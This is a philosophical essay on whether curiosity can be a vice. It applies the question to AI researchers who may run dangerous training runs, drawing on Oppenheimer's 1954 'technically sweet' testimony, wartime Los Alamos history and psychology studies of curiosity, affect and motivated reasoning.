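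Elias Baumgarten defended curiosity on moral grounds in *Curiosity as a Moral Virtue* (2001), noting that the word comes from the Latin *cura*, meaning care or concern. Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies build on this, arguing that curiosity about how other people see the world is a way of caring about them. Hospital staff, for example, have far more authority than a patient and may easily dismiss what she says, but they are less likely to do so if they are curious about her point of view. Stewart-Rozema also connects curiosity with care and adds that counting it as a virtue does not rule out vicious forms.

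If good curiosity is a form of care, then vicious curiosity is presumably interest without concern, which is a moral fault. A researcher might be intensely interested in how her system works but hardly interested in the people it could harm. It would be odd to tell her to be less curious, since she is not curious enough about those people. Someone can therefore have too much curiosity about one thing and too little about another.

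### Knowledge of the thing and knowledge of its dangers

The philosopher Quassim Cassam offers a test for which of these faults are epistemic. In 3:AM's interview *Vices of the mind fake news conspiracy theories bullshit etc*, he says that an epistemic vice systematically obstructs the gaining, keeping or sharing of knowledge and reflects badly on the person who has it.

By Cassam's definition, Heidegger's novelty-seeker has an epistemic vice because she never stays with a question long enough to learn much about it. Griffiths's curious person has one too, at least if he keeps what he knows to himself. Plutarch's busybody gains plenty of knowledge and shares it eagerly, so his vice is probably moral rather than epistemic. Clement also finds out a lot, so his ambition may not be an epistemic vice by this definition, although some philosophers judge intellectual traits by their motives and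 would disagree.

Intense curiosity about a problem helps people learn about it, but it can also keep them from learning about its dangers. A team could learn a great deal about how to make a system more capable and very little about what the system might do in the wrong hands or outside anyone's control. Questions about danger are often duller, take time away from the interesting work, and may have answers that would oblige the team to stop. If fascination regularly leads a researcher to pass over these questions, it obstructs her knowledge of the danger while increasing her knowledge of the rest of the subject. A single missed warning would not be enough to meet Cassam's definition, which requires the obstruction to be systematic. Whether fascination does this to real researchers is a question for psychology.

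One reply is that every specialist is ignorant of most things, and nobody accuses a botanist of vice because her love of ferns has kept her from learning geology. The researcher's case must differ because she ought to know about the dangers of what she is making. So we need a moral judgement about what people owe it to others to find out before we can call her ignorance an epistemic vice.

Ines does not have this kind of vice, because she knows the danger perfectly well and has shared her reasoning with her colleagues. If everyone died, nobody would gain, keep or share any knowledge again, and one could still attribute the vice to her on that basis. But the loss of knowledge would be a very strange explanation of why killing everyone is wrong.

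### Learning by making

Manson's four headings are easy to apply to an invented AI case, though his paper is not about AI. Suppose a team at an AI company has thought of a new training method that works slightly better than the usual one in small trials. The team suspects that with much more computing power, the method would produce a system far more capable than any in existence. Small trials cannot show whether the advantage keeps growing, so the only way to be sure is to train the large system.

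People often defend research by saying that knowledge is harmless until someone uses it. This defence works well for a chemist who calculates on paper that a compound would be poisonous, because someone still has to make the compound, and the chemist or the government can decide before then that nobody should. The team has no such interval because it finds out by building, so its position is closer to Tom's. The fact that the method works may hurt nobody, just as the fact that the substance was poisonous did not hurt Tom, but in both cases finding out brings about the thing that could do the harm. Unlike Tom, though, the team may harm many people besides itself.

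The team could reply that training a system is not the same as releasing it. They could keep the system on isolated computers, test it, and delete it if the tests went badly. This is a much better defence, but it no longer relies on the innocence of knowledge. It depends on how good the isolation is, whether the tests would reveal the danger, and whether people who have wanted for years to see the method work would delete the first system that proved them right.

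Manson's example also raises the question of whether the team could get its answer more safely, as Tom could have from his pharmacopoeia. No reference book covers a system that does not exist yet, but the team could train a series of systems, each somewhat larger than the last, and test each one thoroughly before training the next. This would be slower, and the team would have to be willing to stop while the most interesting question was still open. That willingness is more or less what Manson means by epistemic restraint.

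The inquiry concerns a general fact about a training method. It isn't private, so on Manson's view it is not the sort of fact that people should avoid for its own sake. But he also says that people who seek knowledge for innocent reasons should consider how others might use it. If the method is simple enough to describe on one page, an employee who changes jobs can take it to a less careful company. A rival that hears only that the large run succeeded still learns that such a run is worth paying for.

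The team's purpose will probably be mixed. Some members may hope to cure diseases, others may hope to beat a competitor, and a few simply have to know whether the idea is right. None of them wants people to suffer, as Brad does. Their purpose still matters because it helps determine whether the risk is needless. The hope of curing a terrible disease might justify some danger to others, at least if there is no safer route to the cure. It is hard to see how satisfying one's own curiosity could justify serious danger to people who have not agreed to it.

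As for the context, much depends on what the team has told other people and what they have asked of it. Suppose the company has promised not to train such a system until outside experts have reviewed its precautions, but the team begins before the review is finished because it can't bear to wait. Even if the run proved safe, the team would have broken a promise to people who relied on it. Manson holds that trust requires restraint, though his own example is Tony again, who spends most of a play telephoning the babysitter to check up on her.

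The most serious complaint against the team is therefore a moral one about process. It is also an epistemic complaint if the team has been too absorbed in the method to find out how dangerous the run would be.

### Whether curiosity itself is ever the vice

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that curiosity is ever a vice, because it is a passion, like anger or fear. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, considered it a morally neutral appetite for knowledge. A passion does good in some circumstances and harm in others, and we would not call fear a vice just because some people panic.

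Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies make this case more carefully. They mention the mad scientist who puts others at risk to extend his knowledge as an example of an excessive desire to know, but they are not convinced that curiosity itself is the vice. They follow the philosopher Jason Baehr, who holds that an intellectual virtue requires competence, good motives, good judgement and pleasure in the activity. A person whose curiosity falls short in one of these respects may just lack the virtue, like a child who has not yet learned which questions are rude. If she does have a vice, they think it is a different one. Someone who asks a speaker about his views only to ridicule them is malevolent, and his curiosity just gives him material for the ridicule. Ross similarly thinks that curiosity starts an inquiry and that other virtues, such as conscientiousness, determine whether it goes well.

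The objection is right about the passion, since nobody does wrong just by feeling curious. But people can have a bad disposition towards a good passion, and vicious curiosity is a disposition of this kind. Similarly, irascibility is a vice even though anger is sometimes justified, and gluttony is a vice even though hunger is necessary for life.

Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies could answer that we can already describe the mad scientist as reckless or as having poor judgement, so calling him viciously curious adds nothing. For some people this is probably correct. A man who drives too fast, gambles with his savings and runs dangerous experiments is simply reckless. But imagine a woman who drives carefully, saves for her retirement and would never endanger a stranger for money, yet has several times run an experiment she knew was too dangerous because she could not bear to leave the question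 unanswered. Calling her reckless would misdescribe how she behaves in the rest of her life. Her judgement may be sound too, as Ines's is. It is more accurate to say that she gives in to her curiosity, and from this her employer would also know which decisions she should not make alone.

It seems to matter very little whether one calls this a vice of curiosity or a lack of epistemic restraint. The amount of evidence the accusation requires matters more. To make the accusation fairly, an employer would need to know about more than one occasion and check that the woman was not after something else each time, such as a promotion. Her enthusiasm for the work would not be enough evidence, because her colleagues may well find the same problems just as fascinating and leave them alone when they have to.

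## What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

Oppenheimer doubted that scientists leave such problems alone. He said so on 13 April 1954, the second day of a closed hearing on whether he was a security risk. He had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, and after the war he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In December 1953 the Commission suspended his access to secrets. It cited his old associations with Communists, but it also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and slowing work on it afterwards.

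*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an abridged edition of the transcript, prints the remark near the end of a long answer to Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, who had asked about his work on the committee. Oppenheimer had just said it would not be very meaningful to speculate about how the committee would have responded in 1949 if it had known what physicists learned later, but he went on to do so. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it later, once it works. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making. He found it hard to imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known what it knew by early 1951.

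Oppenheimer was still answering Garrison when he made the remark (transcript, volume II, page 266), but people often print it as a reply to Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, who more or less acted as prosecutor. In that version, Robb asks whether the scientists had not stopped to consider the implications of what they were creating. No such question precedes the remark in the transcript. Adding it makes the remark sound like an excuse for Hiroshima, when Oppenheimer was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb and a committee that had considered the implications at some length.

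Oppenheimer used the phrase again on 16 April. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, asked whether his concern about the hydrogen bomb had grown as the weapon became more practicable. Oppenheimer said the opposite was true, at least of his concern about making the weapon rather than using it. His feeling about development had changed "when the practicabilities became clear". The 1949 design was "a tortured thing", he said, and one could doubt both that it made technical sense and that one would want it. But he said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". This left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon once one had it.

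The stenographer made mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* points to a passage, a few pages after the first remark, in which Oppenheimer seems to say that "you can't make an anomalous rise twice", presumably a mishearing of "an omelette rise twice". But "technically sweet" is probably Oppenheimer's own phrase, because it is unlikely that anyone misheard "sweet" in the same way on two days.

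### The report against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones and can be far more powerful. Physicists had been considering a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, since 1942. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked Oppenheimer's committee whether the United States should develop the Super as fast as possible.

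The committee met on 29 October and, to Oppenheimer's surprise, agreed unanimously that the country should not take the initiative in an all-out programme. In the same report, they recommended making more, better and more varied atomic bombs, but they all hoped that "by one means or another" nobody would develop the Super.

They disagreed somewhat about why. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote in an annex that the Super was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", because its destructive power had no limit. Oppenheimer signed another annex, in which the chemist James Conant wrote that nobody should ever produce such a bomb and that the United States could set an example by declining to. The report estimated that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb. Oppenheimer told the board that the members' objection had been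 that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made".

This makes the remark about sweetness rather puzzling, because it is unclear why a better design would have changed the tone of the report. The committee's members thought that the Super would endanger humanity, and a design that works makes that objection stronger. A better design would have answered them if they had thought instead that the Super would fail.

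The committee also had other reasons for opposing the Super. Oppenheimer described such judgements as "total views", in which one considers how good the weapon is, what the enemy is likely to do and how far the step is inevitable anyway. In 1949 the Super seemed terrible to the members, but they also doubted that it would do enough damage to justify its cost, except perhaps against very large targets. They never had to decide whether they would reject an equally terrible weapon that was worth its cost.

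### What changed in 1951

Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1950 to 1953, described the change to the board. Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam at Los Alamos had suggested that the 1949 design either could not work or would use up more atomic bombs than the country could spare. In June 1951 Dean brought together at Princeton everyone he thought could contribute, with Oppenheimer presiding. Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for the Super, arrived with an entirely new approach, for which historians usually give Ulam a share of the credit. After two days at the blackboard, everyone in the room believed for the first time that they had a feasible idea. Within four days Dean committed money he did not have to a new plant, and the Americans exploded the device in the Pacific in November 1952.

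Dean recalled that Oppenheimer left the meeting "almost thrilled". Dean was a friendly witness, and appearing keen helped Oppenheimer, but Dean said everyone else at the table was enthusiastic too.

The committee had stopped discussing the morality of the weapon well before then. In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Oppenheimer testified that the moral and political issues in the two annexes "were never again mentioned" in the committee's later reports on the subject. The design was still the tortured one for more than a year after that, so the new idea can't have caused the silence. The members fell silent because the president had decided, and the new idea explains at most why some of them later became enthusiastic.

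### Confession or strategy

The remark sounds most like an admission that he felt compelled. Oppenheimer had objected to a weapon on moral grounds, but he dropped his objection to building it after somebody found an elegant way to do so, even though the weapon was no less dangerous to its potential victims in 1951 than in 1949. His answer to Gray fits this reading well, because he said that once he saw how to do it, it was clear to him that one had at least to make the thing.

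When Oppenheimer said that "you could not argue about that", he may have meant only that nobody could still dispute that the programme made technical sense. An engineer can accept that a machine will work without feeling any need to build it. But Oppenheimer went straight to the question of what to do with the weapon once one had it, and skipped whether to have it at all. This omission is probably the best evidence that his answer was a confession, though it is weaker than it looks because Truman had already settled whether to try to build the weapon.

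Somebody who felt no attraction to the design could also have changed his mind in 1951, for strategic reasons. If American physicists could build the bomb, Soviet physicists probably could too, and it would be dangerous to let them be the only ones who had it. Oppenheimer had reasoned this way before. In January 1950 he told a closed session of a congressional committee that the country would be badly off if only the Russians had the hydrogen bomb, and still badly off if both sides had it. By 1954 he thought it had probably been beyond American power to stop the Soviet programme. And when he explained to Gray why his feeling had changed, he used the word "practicabilities", which is much less emotional than "sweet".

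Fear of a rival could well have changed Oppenheimer's view of the bomb, but it doesn't explain well why the arguing should come after the technical success. He did not mention the Soviet Union in either remark. His case for restraint in 1949 had rested partly on the belief that Soviet weapons work was imitative, and a better American design would give the Soviets something better to imitate. A strategist who feared that a rival could build the weapon would also want to argue about how to respond before building it himself, since an offer to renounce it might be worth more then.

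### A man defending himself

Oppenheimer was also trying to save his reputation. The charges against him included a lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. That charge so angered other scientists that 214 of them at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to the Commission in protest, the Federation of American Scientists reported that summer. It would help him if he had objected to a bad design and stopped objecting when a good one turned up, and even more if any other scientist would have done the same.

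According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer maintained that in 1949 he had opposed only a "crash program", one pursued at top priority with no chance to weigh alternatives. But the annex he had signed rejected the Super without any such qualification. In the exchange that Time printed, Robb asked whether this meant opposition at any time. Oppenheimer first answered "At that time", then said the committee had made clear to the Commission that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". The board did not accept that he had opposed only a crash program. It found that he had strongly opposed the weapon on moral and political grounds, and had questioned the feasibility of the work until the late spring of 1951, as Time's *A Matter of Character* reported.

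So we should discount the remark somewhat, because a witness accused of having too many scruples has a motive to exaggerate how easily he gets over them. But if Oppenheimer had only wanted to look cooperative, he would have said only that the old design was no good. Instead, in the same answer, he read out Fermi and Rabi's sentence calling the weapon an evil thing, and insisted that the committee had not based its advice on feasibility.

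### A claim about scientists

Read literally, Oppenheimer's remark is a generalization about how scientists behave. He introduced it as his judgement "in these things", spoke of what "you" do, and gave the atomic bomb as his example. AI researchers who quote the remark have mostly read it this way. This reading is compatible with the others, since Oppenheimer could have been defending himself with a generalization that he believed and that was also true of him.

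Oppenheimer's remark supports the charge against curiosity only if it was a confession or a generalization. If he was making a strategic point, he was moved by fear of a rival. If he was only protecting himself, the remark is not good evidence about anyone's motives. I read it as a mixture, because his words best fit a generalization and the occasion gave him a reason to offer one. The generalization, at least, can be tested against what happened during the war.

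### Who opposed making the atomic bomb?

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos from Britain early in 1944 and left before the end of the year, for reasons he explained in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He had joined because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In March 1944, according to a Nuclear Museum profile, he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say at dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This shocked him, but he stayed until he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and then he asked to go home.

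Rotblat is therefore a counterexample to the claim that nobody opposed making the bomb, although he had helped to make it for most of a year. He seems to have been a rare exception. A writer in The New York Review of Books, who heard the story from Rotblat, knew of no other scientist who left for that reason. The writer also reports that security officers threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, so he agreed to say that he wanted to be nearer his family. Rules like this may partly explain Oppenheimer's impression that nobody objected, because they hid dissent from the people who stayed.

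Rotblat's account is some of the best evidence for what Oppenheimer said about motive. Rotblat, who left the project himself, asked why so many scientists who had come because of Germany stayed when that reason disappeared. The most frequent answer, he wrote in a passage that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", a strong urge to find out whether their predictions would come true. These colleagues thought that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test, which is almost exactly the order of events that Oppenheimer described.

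He published this about forty years later, after campaigning for many years against nuclear weapons, and based it on conversations rather than a survey. He gave other reasons too. Some colleagues hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he also blamed the psychology of war, including in Oppenheimer's case.

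Oppenheimer told the board that work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered, because "we were still more frantic to have the job done". Curiosity could explain that, but so could the war with Japan, in which thousands of people were dying every week. Oppenheimer had also suggested changes to the bomb that would have used the scarce nuclear material more efficiently, and Groves turned them down because they might cause a delay. That one decision counts against elegance as the main motive.

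### The arguments in Chicago

Oppenheimer's claim that argument comes after technical success fits less well at the project's Chicago laboratory, which had built the first nuclear reactor. In June 1945, more than a month before the first bomb test, a committee there led by the physicist James Franck sent a report to the government. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and start an arms race. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

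The Franck Report objected to how the government might use the bomb, so it does not contradict Oppenheimer's statement that nobody opposed making it. It does contradict his statement about timing. The physicist Leo Szilard then circulated a petition against using the bomb, which gathered 70 signatures despite objections from military authorities, according to Global Zero's *Scientists and the Bomb*. Katharine Way, who signed it, was already troubled about using the bomb before the test.

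Oppenheimer knew about the dispute at the time. The day before his remark, he told the board that he and the physicists Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton had been asked in 1945 whether to use the bomb. He thought they were asked because distinguished colleagues had petitioned against it. The four replied that scientists had no special competence to decide, and that exploding a bomb "as a firecracker over a desert" was unlikely to impress anyone. Oppenheimer called Chicago the "hotbed" of the discussion and said he heard very little of it at Los Alamos.

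There was much more argument in Chicago, where the scientists had finished most of their part of the work by 1945, than at Los Alamos, where they were still trying to make the bomb function. We would expect roughly this difference if absorption in an unsolved problem crowds out other questions. But this is only one comparison, and the laboratories differed in other ways. Chicago had Szilard, who had worried about the bomb for longer than almost anyone, and Los Alamos had Oppenheimer, who did not encourage such discussions. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1982 interview with the historian of science Owen Gingerich (hosted by the Nuclear Museum) that Oppenheimer was unwilling to talk with him about the morality of building the bomb. Teller regretted for years that Oppenheimer had so easily persuaded him to stay out of the Szilard affair. So Oppenheimer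 himself caused some of the silence that he later reported as a fact about scientists.

Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave the board the plainest support for Oppenheimer's version of events. He was unhappy to admit that he had paid little attention to moral questions during the war, and said that he and his colleagues began to think about them only when the bomb fell on Japan, or perhaps a little before. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Historical Objections from Scientists Working on the First Bomb* quotes him as saying that films from Hiroshima showed destruction "far beyond anything we had visualised", although he and his colleagues had calculated something very close to it.

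Bethe agreed with Oppenheimer about when the moral thinking started, but he gave a different reason. He said that he and his colleagues had a very hard job to do and wanted to contribute to victory. He did not mention beauty or curiosity. People who work sixteen hours a day on a dull task for a cause they believe in may also put off asking whether they should be doing it. Whether fascination makes them more likely to put it off is a question for psychology, because Bethe's memory of his own motives can't separate the effect of fascination from that of hard work for a cause.

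### "An organic necessity"

Oppenheimer had given a longer account of these motives on 2 November 1945, just after he resigned as director. He listed the reasons people had given for joining in a speech to his former colleagues, which Los Alamos National Laboratory republished in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. They had feared a German bomb, though this fear "wore off a little" as victory became certain. Some were curious and some wanted adventure, and he said "rightly so" of both. Others argued that the world ought to know what was possible, or that the United States was the country least likely to cause a disaster with the weapon. He thought he had said all these things himself at one time or another.

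He then set the list aside and said that, "when you come right down to it", they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", and that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". This sounds even more like compulsion than the 1954 remark. It is also better evidence in one respect, because he said it nine years earlier to people who had done the work with him, when nobody was accusing him of obstructing anything.

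However, Oppenheimer went on to describe this necessity as a matter of principle. A scientist, he said, believes that it is good to find out how the world works, and good to give humanity the greatest possible power to control it. Someone can act on such a belief without being compelled, and we can ask whether the belief is true. Aquinas would have agreed that knowledge is good and asked how the desire for it affected the person. The claim about power is harder to accept, especially from a man who said later in the same speech that atomic weapons would be very cheap and that wars had become intolerable.

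The belief in knowledge is also a poor explanation for the work on the bomb. Earlier in the speech, Oppenheimer told his audience that no revolutionary ideas had gone into the bomb, and that he did not feel any of them had learned very much from it "in a deep sense". If so, a desire to understand nature can't have been most of their motivation. They wanted to make the bomb work, and to see whether it would. "Technically sweet" is a more honest description of that desire than the talk of finding out how the world works.

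One of Oppenheimer's proposals for an international agreement was that nations make no bombs at all. He did not conclude that scientists must keep building, and he evidently thought that people could stop such work if governments agreed to stop, even if one scientist alone could not stop it.

The physicist Freeman Dyson explained the attraction differently. In *The Day After Trinity*, a 1981 documentary about Oppenheimer, he said that he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself, and that it was "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". Dyson had not worked on the wartime bomb, but in the late 1950s he had helped design a spaceship to be propelled by nuclear explosions. He described the thrill of commanding the energy of the stars and being able to lift a million tons of rock into the sky. He called this "technical arrogance" and blamed it, in some ways, for all our troubles.

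The glitter Dyson described is a feeling of power, similar to the wish for control that Griffiths attributed to the curious. Someone could feel it about a weapon whose design was ugly or no longer surprising. Oppenheimer's sweetness belongs to the solution, so it ought to fade once the problem is solved, whereas the pleasure of commanding a great force might well increase after the first success. Both men spoke as if no scientist could resist, but Rotblat did, although he never claimed to have found the work dull.

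## How fascination can distort a judgement of risk

A fascinated researcher who runs a dangerous experiment may have misjudged the danger, or she may have judged it correctly and gone ahead anyway, like the invented researcher Ines. Psychologists have studied several ways that wanting or liking something affects how people treat a danger. Some change people's estimate of the danger, and others change only what people do about it. The experiments mostly involved students and small harms, so we have to ask how far each result applies to experts whose work could harm everyone.

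### Accepting harm in order to know

Loewenstein's influential review *The psychology of curiosity* (1994) described curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in their knowledge. For example, someone who has just watched a magic trick may badly want an explanation that she didn't miss before seeing it. Loewenstein thought this account could explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsiveness, and why the answer so often disappoints. On this view, an inventor would feel the deprivation especially strongly about a design that will almost certainly work, because the only thing she doesn't know about it is whether it does.

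If curiosity is like hunger, people should be willing to suffer a little to relieve it. Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested this by leaving 54 college students alone with ten pens while the students waited for what they thought was the real study. Half of the pens gave an electric shock when clicked, and the students could avoid every shock by leaving the pens alone. For 27 of the students, red stickers marked the pens that would shock and green stickers marked the harmless ones. The other 27 saw only yellow stickers and knew that some of the pens would shock. On average, the uninformed students clicked about five pens, while the informed students clicked about one green pen and two red ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*.

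In these averages, uncertainty seems to have increased the number of clicks much more than the number of shocks. If half of the yellow pens were live, five clicks would have brought two or three shocks, compared with about two for students who knew which pens to avoid. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that the uninformed students got more shocks. The informed students also clicked more red pens than green ones, perhaps because they were bored or curious about what a shock feels like.

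Another experiment in the series replaced the shocks with sounds. Participants saw 48 buttons on a screen, each of which played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. People whose buttons mostly had question marks clicked about 39, compared with about 28 for people whose buttons mostly had labels identifying the sound. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards, so they do not seem to have clicked for pleasure.

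Later evidence supports only part of this. In the experiments of *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people asked to entertain themselves with their own thoughts could also give themselves four kinds of shock, including one of random strength. People who mainly wanted to resolve uncertainty should have favoured the random shock, but participants showed no clear preference, and a large majority tried all four. Many said in interviews that they had been curious, and fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, where they could try each strength beforehand. So curiosity probably played a part, but they may have been curious about the shocks themselves rather than eager to resolve uncertainty.

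The experiments in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) are the most useful for assessing the charge against AI researchers, because they measured how people judged the danger separately from what they did about it. Participants watched a professional magician perform a trick and rated how curious they were about the secret. They then saw a wheel of fortune showing their chance of winning a gamble, from about 17 to 83 percent. If they gambled and won, they might learn the secret after the session, and if they lost, they could expect an electric shock. The electrodes stayed attached to them throughout. In other trials the prize was food, and the participants had arrived hungry.

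The first 32 participants gambled less when a shock was more likely and more when they were more curious. In the statistical model, which combined the magic and food trials, a one-step increase in the rating multiplied the odds of gambling by about 2.1, and a one-step increase in the chance of a shock multiplied them by about 0.46, so the two roughly cancelled out. Lau and colleagues found the same two tendencies in another 61 people tested in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks.

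To test whether curious people gambled more because curiosity made them feel lucky, the team asked 29 new participants to estimate their chance of winning before they decided. The estimates followed the odds on the wheel, and curiosity did not detectably shift them. A comparison of statistical models favoured the model without curiosity by about 175 to 1. So the curious participants seem to have seen the danger as clearly as anyone else and accepted more of it, as Ines does.

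The wheel showed the odds, though, so participants had little room to misjudge them. Researchers can't read off the chance that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe in the same way, so curiosity could still distort their estimates of it. The experiment is better evidence that people can knowingly accept a danger out of curiosity than that curiosity never affects their estimates.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to experts. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that Hsee has asked whether scientists might develop weapons of mass destruction just to satisfy their curiosity, "without sufficient attention to potential risks". We can't tell from his experiments, because the students risked only a brief pain, and only to themselves. Somebody who would accept a shock to learn a magician's secret might refuse to give one to a stranger. Scientists may be more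 curious than most people, but they are used to waiting years for an answer.

Researchers may still be tempted by an experiment after deciding against it. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) examines the wish to find out what would have happened if one had chosen differently, which people often pursue even though the answer may bring regret. A team that cancelled a large training run would be left with the question of what it would have produced.

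Curiosity might even make people less careful about unrelated things. *Curiosity Tempts Indulgence*, by Wiggin, Reimann and Jain, reports five experiments in which unsatisfied curiosity led people to indulge themselves in areas unrelated to what they were curious about, apparently because it made them want rewards in general. I would not rely on this. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, effects in which a feeling from one task influences an unrelated one are seldom very large, and one study that found such an effect may have a hidden flaw in its design.

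### Liking a technology and fearing it less

When people can't easily look up the odds, their feelings about a thing may affect how dangerous they think it is. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people often judge a hazard by their overall impression of it, because this is easier than weighing its advantages and dangers separately. The paper called this shortcut the affect heuristic. Affect here means a sense that something is good or bad, which people may have without being aware of it (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007, *The affect heuristic*).

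If people judge a technology by whether they like it, those who like it should think it both more useful and less dangerous than those who dislike it do. Among the technologies that societies allow, the more dangerous ones are probably more useful, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. But in surveys, people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think its risks are low.

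Finucane and colleagues first tried to strengthen this pattern by hurrying people. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half of the students had roughly five seconds for each rating. If people fall back on their feelings when they have no time to think, the hurried students should have tended more strongly to rate beneficial things as safe. They did for 19 of the 23 items. For chemical plants, the correlation between rated risk and rated benefit was −0.62 among the hurried students and −0.10 among the others. The difference was smaller when the researchers correlated each student's ratings across the items. Those correlations averaged −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, which was borderline statistically significant.

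A second experiment, with just over 200 students in Oregon, is better evidence that one judgement affects the other. Each student read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, all three describing either high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The researchers left benefits out of the passages about risk, and vice versa. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits, which the passage had not mentioned, from 5.25 to 6.02. The charge against AI researchers depends on the opposite effect, in which a technology's attractions make it seem safer. Students who read about high benefits did, on average, lower their risk ratings for all three technologies.

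The effect was not universal. The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half of the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 23 percent and stayed the same in 31 percent. Some of the students may also have been reasoning sensibly, since someone who learns that a technology is extremely useful might infer that its owners can afford to make it safe.

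A researcher who finds a design beautiful probably has a warm feeling about it, and the affect heuristic would lead her to underrate its danger. But people can also be fascinated by what repels them, like the crowd around the corpse in Augustine's *Confessions*. If the affect heuristic works as described, a researcher who is drawn to AI with dread should overrate its danger. So this evidence suggests that fascinated people underrate danger only when they are also pleased by what fascinates them.

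Students who rate chemical plants in five seconds have little to go on except their impressions, whereas a chemical engineer knows how such plants fail. We therefore expect an expert's feelings to matter less where she has good data. AI researchers have good data on many things, such as how much computing power a training run needs, but none on how often systems more capable than people cause catastrophes. On that question they may be closer to the students than to the engineer, despite their knowledge of the technology. None of the ratings were probabilities, so the experiments do not show how far feelings might shift a researcher's estimate.

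### Finding reasons to carry on

Even an expert who has thought about the danger for years could be biased by her feelings. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, and Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that it seems careful to the person doing it. People try to construct a justification that would convince an impartial observer, but what they want affects which facts and rules they think of. They don't notice this selection, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda took from other psychologists.

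In one of her own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Heavy consumers might have had other reasons to think caffeine safe, but men who consumed a lot would presumably have had the same reasons, and they were no less convinced than other men. The difference among the women also appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious, so the women who doubted the evidence were those with the most to lose if it was true.

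Kunda also describes a later experiment she ran with B. R. Sherman, in which people assessed a study about caffeine and a serious disease. Readers with a reason to dislike the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated them as less sound. They still read carefully enough to tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, so their bias had limits. In general, Kunda found that people accept unwelcome evidence when they cannot find a plausible way to reject it.

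Those limits may not restrain an AI researcher much. Arguments that future AI could cause a catastrophe depend on assumptions nobody can yet test, and a specialist can find a real weakness in almost any of them. She could find weaknesses in the reassuring arguments too if she looked as hard. Well-informed people publicly defend very different estimates of the risk, so she can lower hers from 10 percent to 4 percent without believing anything her colleagues would find absurd. Her expertise might even make this easier, because she can think of more objections than a layperson can.

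But experts also have reasons to be accurate. Kunda reviews many studies in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought harder and showed less bias. Other scientists will read a researcher's work and look for mistakes. Their scrutiny helps most when they do not share her wishes, and it helps only with the claims she submits to them, which may never include her private estimate of the chance of disaster.

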